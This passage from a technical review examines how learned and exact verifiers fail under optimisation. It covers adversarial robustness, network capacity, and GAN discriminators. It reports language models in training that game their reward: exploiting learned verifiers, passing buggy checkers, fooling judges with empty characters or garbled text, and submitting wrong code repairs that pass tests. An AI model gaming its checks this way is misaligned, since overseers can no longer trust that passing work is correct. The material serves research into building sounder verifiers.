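
Which outputs receive labels also matters. In the small task, the verifier improved more from 150 labels for programs it had selected than from 1,500 labels for random programs. This advantage disappeared with real Python code, where 240 labels for selected programs gave no better result than 720 for random ones. Reddy and Karmakar do not know why.

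Gupta and Joshi report mixed results for updating the scorer in other settings. In one study, the reward was a language model's confidence in its own answers. The model exploited a frozen scorer by about step 100, but a scorer updated during training was not exploited during the full 150 steps. Longer runs in other studies collapsed even with updating. A model's confidence contains no independent information about whether its answers are right, and updating the scorer cannot add any.

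Another study they review retrained a judge once, on short strings known to fool it. Across ten runs, the average number of false acceptances during later training fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. GAN training has a similar limitation, since it corrects errors the generator has already found.

### A verifier that resisted

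Some learned verifiers resist being fooled. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of language model that check a mathematical answer against a known solution: generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and discriminative verifiers, which give the verdict directly. "Discriminative" here does not imply adversarial training or a comparison of real and generated data.

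In most training runs, a coded check graded each answer first, and the language model rechecked only the answers it rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the generative verifier, the trained system averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the coded check alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this verifier for its task. On a fixed set of answers, the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But the fine-tuned verifier did worse as a reward. The system in training learned to exploit it, and the best average score was only 55.6.

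Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers with simple tricks such as empty characters and garbled text. All the generative verifiers were easy to fool. According to Gupta and Joshi, the most successful patterns worked in up to 77.9% of cases. The discriminative verifiers were much more robust, and a training run that used one of them to provide the reward showed no sign of exploitation.

This result counts against the idea that every learned verifier fails under optimisation, but it is less clear how far it extends to other verifiers. This verifier was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, while a GAN discriminator has no such reference. The system being trained may also have missed a weakness in the verifier that a longer or more thorough search would reveal.

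A verifier can be exploited even if it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Reddy and Karmakar's regression outputs only a number, and both the search and the language model exploited it. A verifier that withstands one kind of search can apparently still fail against another. Gupta and Joshi describe a learned scorer of reasoning steps that resisted gradient attacks but failed when a language model trained against it.

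One partial explanation for such differences is that a policy must produce a false acceptance often enough for training to reinforce it. In one controlled experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A different trigger, which earned the undeserved reward only half the time, had no such effect because the policy gained too little reward from using it. A verifier with dangerous errors can therefore appear safe as long as the policy does not find them or gains too little from them.

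### Exact checks

Running a program or comparing an answer with a key avoids many of the mistakes of a learned score, but these checks also accept some wrong outputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding them many altered inputs to find errors. Ray wrote checkers with deliberate but plausible bugs, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer or running only the tests that the programmer can see, and compared them with stricter versions.

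| Checker | False acceptances with bugs | False acceptances after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Structured commands to software tools | 86.9% | 0% |
| Program code | 55.7% | 0% |

The inputs were meant to trigger these bugs, so the rates do not estimate how often working checkers fail. The zeros likewise apply only to the cases tested. The more useful finding is that a search with access only to the reward found a false acceptance within two queries in 94 of 100 trials with the mathematical checker and 98 of 100 with the command checker.

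Ray also tested *math-verify*, a widely used open-source library. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that his rules counted as incorrect. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer as required. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task demands. A stricter checker rejected them, but it could read fewer of the answers.

Huang and colleagues tested three coded checkers of mathematical answers, including this library. More than 99% of accepted answers were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. These false rejections slow learning by withholding reward for correct answers, but they don't give a policy wrong answers to exploit.

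A verifier can also use exact checks for only the parts of a task that suit them. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) evaluate AI agents that carry out tasks with simulated phone apps. Their verifier compares items such as identity numbers exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. They tested it on 450 hand-labelled records of agents' actions.

| Verifier | Valid share of accepted records | Share of valid records accepted |
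|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 53% | 83% |
| Exact comparison with a language model for text | 99% | 95% |

Together with the reported agreement rates of 72% and 98%, these figures imply that roughly a third of the records were valid. The language model alone must have accepted about a third of the invalid records, and the combined verifier about 0.4%. If only 1 record in 1,000 were valid, the filtering formula implies that about 0.25% of the records accepted by the language model would be valid, and very roughly 20% of those accepted by the combined verifier. Exact comparison makes a large difference, but most accepted records would still be invalid when valid ones are this rare.

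Checking program code by running tests is only as reliable as the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which wrong repairs passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Formal proof checkers are stricter, but the checker in the proof language Lean only confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. If someone has translated the original problem into the wrong statement, a correct proof of that statement will still pass.

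## Whether limited capacity is the cause

A successful attack proves that D disagrees with V at some input, but not that a larger network would have agreed. The disagreement can come from any of the three errors distinguished earlier, from a training target other than V, or from inputs that lack the information needed to decide. Each cause has a different remedy, so anyone repairing a verifier has to identify which one is responsible.

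### How each cause would show itself

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | With ample data labelled by V, training and test error meet at a level above zero | A larger or better-suited network |
| Estimation error | Training error is far below test error | More data |
| Optimisation error | Other weights for the same network have a lower training loss | Longer training, new starts or a better optimiser |
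| A target other than V | D separates new samples from its training sources well but still accepts invalid inputs | Labels from V |
| Missing information | Valid and invalid cases look the same to the network | More informative inputs |

Training error and the effect of network size can both mislead about whether limited capacity is the cause. A small network can fit a small sample perfectly, so a low training error does not rule out approximation error. Larger networks are often easier to train, so an improvement with size may come from lower optimisation error. Larger networks may also need more data, so a lack of improvement does not rule out a capacity problem.

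The answer also depends on which error one measures. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted change leads to a wrong decision. A network that is large enough to achieve a low ordinary error can still be too small to achieve a low robust error.

### Network size in adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial training as the problem of choosing weights θ to minimise

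E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the loss on an image x with label y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. They argue that this takes a more complicated boundary than ordinary classification. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares of permitted changes around them.

They tested this on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a layer of 64 units. They then doubled its size repeatedly. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave the same answer for every image, although they classified accurately after ordinary training. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

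A network that gives every image the same answer fails on its training images too, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity. Optimisation error could also be the cause, since they don't rule out that the small networks had better weights that training failed to find.

Making the network larger did not solve the problem on harder images. Their final MNIST network classified 89.3% of test digits correctly under the strongest attack with full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers ten times the usual width classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% of attacked ones.

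*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that larger networks are more robust. Wider networks resisted simple gradient attacks better, but they were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a fooling input by solving an optimisation problem. A network that better resists one attack may therefore not be more robust in general.

### A task that needs an exponentially large network

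In the worst case, robustness can require far more capacity than ordinary accuracy. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove this for two classes of points, A and B, in a d-dimensional cube of side 1. They make these assumptions:

- Every point in A is at least 2ε from every point in B, so a classifier that withstands all changes smaller than ε does exist.
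- A flat boundary separates A from B, so the ordinary task is easy.
- The data distribution does not neglect any part of A or B. Each part has at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution.
- The attacker may move an input by cε, where c is any number between 0 and 1.

For some such A and B, a ReLU network needs at least on the order of (1/2ε)^((d−1)/6) weights to get its robust error below a certain positive constant. When distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the proof goes roughly as follows.

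1. Lay a grid over the first d − 1 coordinates, with K positions along each, where K is about 1/(2ε). Neighbouring positions are then at least 2ε apart.
2. Put one data point at each grid position. Set its last coordinate slightly above 1/2 if it belongs to A and slightly below 1/2 if it belongs to B. The classes may follow any pattern, and the plane at height 1/2 always separates them.
3. The attacker can push every point onto that plane. The last coordinate then reveals nothing, so a robust classifier must know the class of each grid position.
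4. Suppose some network with M weights can do this for each pattern. A single design with about M³ weights can then imitate all of these networks, so it can produce every pattern on K^(d−1) points.
5. By the counting argument used earlier for approximation rates, the square of that design's number of weights, M⁶, must be at least about K^(d−1). A longer counting argument covers networks that misclassify up to a tenth of the points.

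With ε = 0.05 and d = 100, the bound is about 3 × 10^16 weights, up to a constant factor, while describing a flat boundary in the same space takes 101 numbers.

The flat boundary relies on a tiny difference in one coordinate, much like a non-robust feature. Without that coordinate, the task is to fit a table of unrelated entries. A real V usually has some regularity from place to place, and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Li and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have poor robustness on real test images because of limited expressive power, but they don't prove it.

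A ReLU network with about Nd weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can provably resist attacks on all N of its training examples, where d is the input dimension. A network can therefore be robust on its whole training set and still be too small to be robust on new inputs. This makes it hard to distinguish approximation error from estimation error on a finite dataset.

If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in roughly k instead of d. But this result applies only to attacks that stay on the surface.

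### Recent measurements of model size

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not agree on whether larger models are more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds a steady benefit among image models. If x is the number of parameters, the average attack success rate in percent follows

141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ x

so a tenfold increase in size lowers it by about 13 percentage points. The measured rates range from nearly 50% for a small network to below 15% for one of the largest. The tests behind this average include random noise, masks over parts of the image, and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images. None of them follows the network's gradient, so the trend says little about deliberate searches.

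Reward models, which score text, are closer to verifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often against the larger models, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise finds that, for chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the benefits of size vary with the type of attack.

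The training method may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models learn from fewer attacked examples but use more computation. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that the robustness of models that match documents to queries followed no clear trend with size after ordinary training but a smooth one after adversarial training. Extra capacity seems to help most when the training objective rewards robustness, so the objective is a likely cause of failure in models that were not trained for robustness.

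### Robustness can need more data

A verifier can have exactly the right form and still be easy to fool because it was trained on too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes with Gaussian noise.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features. In one class, each feature has a mean of 1 or −1, in an unknown pattern. The other class has the opposite pattern, and all features have noise with a standard deviation of 3. A learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x. If an attacker may change every feature by 0.5, the most damaging change lowers the correct class's score by half the sum of the absolute weights.

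| Training examples | Average score of the correct class | Reduction by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 12,600 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 5,800 |

The score of a new input typically varies by about 1,000 or less. A classifier trained on one example is therefore almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but the attack fools it on nearly every input. With nine training examples, the attack almost always fails. The classifier has 10,000 weights in both cases, but the additional examples average out the noise in those weights, which the attacker would otherwise exploit.

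When the noise is of order d^(1/4), about ε²√d examples are enough to train a classifier that resists changes of ε in each feature. Schmidt and colleagues show that every learning method needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples, whatever model it uses, so a larger network can't make up for missing examples.

Their experiments on real images follow the same pattern. A wide network resisted attacks on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They also trained networks on different shares of three image datasets, choosing the best network size each time. The networks needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy on attacked images than on unattacked ones.

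One experiment on MNIST replaced a network's first layer with fixed filters that turned the nearly black-and-white pixels into clearer signals. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust, although the original network could have learned the same filters. The change reduced the network's capacity, so the original problem can't have been too little capacity. Similar filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

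The gap on CIFAR-10 fits both this explanation and Li and colleagues' explanation. One way to choose between them would be to add data without changing the network's size. Test accuracy under attack should keep rising if data is the limit. If capacity is the limit, it should level off, and training accuracy should fall to meet it.

Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, which is whether the decision stays the same under attack. Stability doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabelled images can improve it, as they did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This could be useful for verifiers, because labels from V are often hard to obtain. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more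 data can reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained models on unaltered inputs.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that, for some distributions, the number of examples needed to generalise exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the distribution. A small network may therefore be able to represent V even when there is too little data to learn it.

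### A discriminator that memorised its photographs

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) provides direct evidence of overfitting in a GAN discriminator. The paper's model, BigGAN, generated the best ImageNet images of its time. Its discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of the validation photographs. The result was the same under different methods of regularisation.

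Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminators memorised the training set. They see this as consistent with a discriminator's role, which is to give the generator a useful signal rather than to generalise. But such a discriminator, used as a verifier, would reject almost half of new genuine photographs.

A forum discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, offers several explanations for the 50–55% figure. One participant concludes that the discriminator does no better than chance. The post's author finds the figure odd, because the discriminator should accept almost none of the new photographs if it accepts only those it has memorised, and almost all of them if it has learned what photographs look like. The author tentatively suggests that the network behaves erratically on anything other than its training photographs and the generator's output. Another participant suggests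 that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph and keeps the generator out of it, and that these regions shrink as training continues.

Both test sets contained only real photographs, so the figure is an acceptance rate and does not by itself show that the discriminator was guessing. Its loss approached zero during training, which implies that it also rejected most generated images, and these were new in every round. If it rejected 98% of generated images and accepted 52% of new photographs, its accuracy on an even mixture of the two would be 75%. It would still be a poor verifier, but it would have learned something beyond the training photographs.

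The gap of more than 40 points between the two sets of photographs is a clear sign of estimation error. GAN training got worse when Brock and colleagues tried a smaller discriminator, which might be expected to memorise less. They judged it only by how the GAN trained, so it is unknown whether it was better at recognising new photographs.

The forum participants also discuss why BigGAN's training was much more stable on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images, than on ImageNet. One participant estimates that 500,000 steps would pass through JFT-300M only about 3.4 times. That leaves less opportunity to memorise individual images. Neither the paper nor the discussion gives the discriminator's accuracy on new images from that dataset.

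### Longer training can increase memorisation

Optimisation error is a reason to train a verifier for longer, but longer training can also make overfitting worse. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analyse this in a simplified GAN where training adjusts a probability density directly instead of using a generator. The discriminator is a weighted sum of random ReLU units, with a penalty on large weights, and is always the best response to the current density.

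After training for time t on n examples, the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions is at most

√d (A/√t + Bt/√n)

where A measures how far the starting density is from the true one, and B grows only slowly with the dimension d. The first term shrinks as training fits the density to the data. The second grows because the density gradually picks up accidental features of the sample. The best time to stop is proportional to n^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors in d, which makes the bound proportional to n^(−1/6). With 64 times as many examples and four times as much training, the bound falls by half.

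If training continues indefinitely, the learned distribution converges to the training examples, leaving the discriminator almost no difference to detect. Yang and E regard a discriminator's inability to tell a large sample from the whole distribution as an advantage because it slows memorisation, although Arora and colleagues had regarded it as a weakness. Yang and E's theorem assumes that A is finite, and it describes the learned distribution rather than the discriminator's errors on individual inputs. Still, it shows that a model with the same design and training data can generalise well or badly depending on when training stops.

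### Inputs that do not contain the answer

If valid and invalid cases give the network identical inputs, improving the network or its training cannot help. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a bound for cases that partly overlap. This single-author preprint is about gates that accept or reject changes to an AI system's own parameters, but its inequality is standard and applies to any yes-or-no decision.

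Let f be the false-acceptance rate and t the share of valid cases that the verifier accepts. The simplest version of the bound has a short proof:

1. Let r be the ratio between how likely a set of features is among valid cases and how likely it is among invalid ones. For the bound to be useful, the average of r² over invalid cases has to be finite.
2. Let 1_A equal 1 for features that the verifier accepts and 0 for all others. Its average over invalid cases is f, and the average of r × 1_A over invalid cases is t.
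3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, t is at most √(average of r²) × √f.

Scrivens uses a more general inequality, t ≤ C f^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If one of them is a Gaussian and the other is the same Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation, the simple version gives t ≤ 1.65√f. The best possible classifier does even worse than this allows:

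| False-acceptance rate f | Simple bound on t, one standard deviation apart | Best possible t, one apart | Best possible t, three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 9.2% | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 0.009% | 4.0% |

The best classifier here is a single linear unit with a threshold, so a larger network cannot improve on it. In other cases, such as the pseudorandom strings of Chen and colleagues, the information is present but too hard for any network of practical size to extract, so in an experiment it could appear to be missing.

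The bound applies to the features the verifier receives. If V is a fixed function of the complete input, no input is both valid and invalid, so a verifier that receives the complete input may be able to avoid the bound. Scrivens excludes perfectly separable cases for this reason.

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with a sound verifier, one that never accepts an unsafe change. The verifier starts from parameters known to be safe with a margin m and accepts any new parameters within a distance m/L of them, where L is a Lipschitz constant for how fast the system's behaviour changes with its parameters. This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, but the bound does not apply to it because the region it accepts contains no unsafe parameters, which violates the assumption of overlap.

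The verifier's soundness depends on a correct value of L. If the value used is too small, the accepted region may contain unsafe parameters. In a test on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters, Scrivens estimated L from trial changes and multiplied the estimate by five. With that value, the formula would have allowed a radius of about 97, but he capped it at 2.53. All 50 changes tested within that radius were safe. This supports the verifier but does not prove it sound, since 50 safe results are compatible with almost 6% of such changes being unsafe.

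### An experiment to separate the causes

In a synthetic task, V is known everywhere, so an experimenter can change one possible cause at a time. Suppose each input has 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and V depends only on the first, switching between valid and invalid 20 times as that coordinate rises from 0 to 1. By the earlier argument about straight pieces, a network with one hidden layer of fewer than 19 ReLUs must misjudge some inputs. With 20 ReLUs, it can be right everywhere except possibly at the switching points, and the experimenter can work out suitable weights by hand.

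1. Train networks with 10, 20, 80 and 320 hidden units on 1,000 to 1 million examples labelled by V. Use several training lengths and random starts, and test every combination of size, data and training length.
2. Measure each network's error on its training examples and on new inputs. Then run the same search against every network, starting from invalid inputs that it rejects. Count a success only if the network accepts the altered input and V still rejects it.
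3. Start some of the 20-unit networks from the hand-calculated weights.
4. Replace the labels from V with "real" and "generated", using a generator that produces inputs from only half of the invalid intervals.
5. Return to labels from V, but round the first coordinate to the nearest tenth before the network sees it, so that some valid and invalid inputs look the same.

The 10-unit networks are too small to avoid errors. If a 320-unit network fits 1,000 examples but fails on new inputs, and more data corrects this, the cause is estimation error. A network trained on few examples may give the 19 irrelevant coordinates small accidental weights that a search can exploit.

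With the labels from step 4, false acceptances in the intervals the generator never reaches would suggest that the training target is the cause, especially if they persist in large networks with plenty of data. In step 5, errors should remain at every network size and training length until the network receives the exact coordinate again.

If the 20-unit network with hand-calculated weights resists every search, 20 units provide enough capacity. The 80-unit networks might still resist the search much better than the 20-unit ones when both are trained from random starts, but only because the extra units make good weights easier to find.
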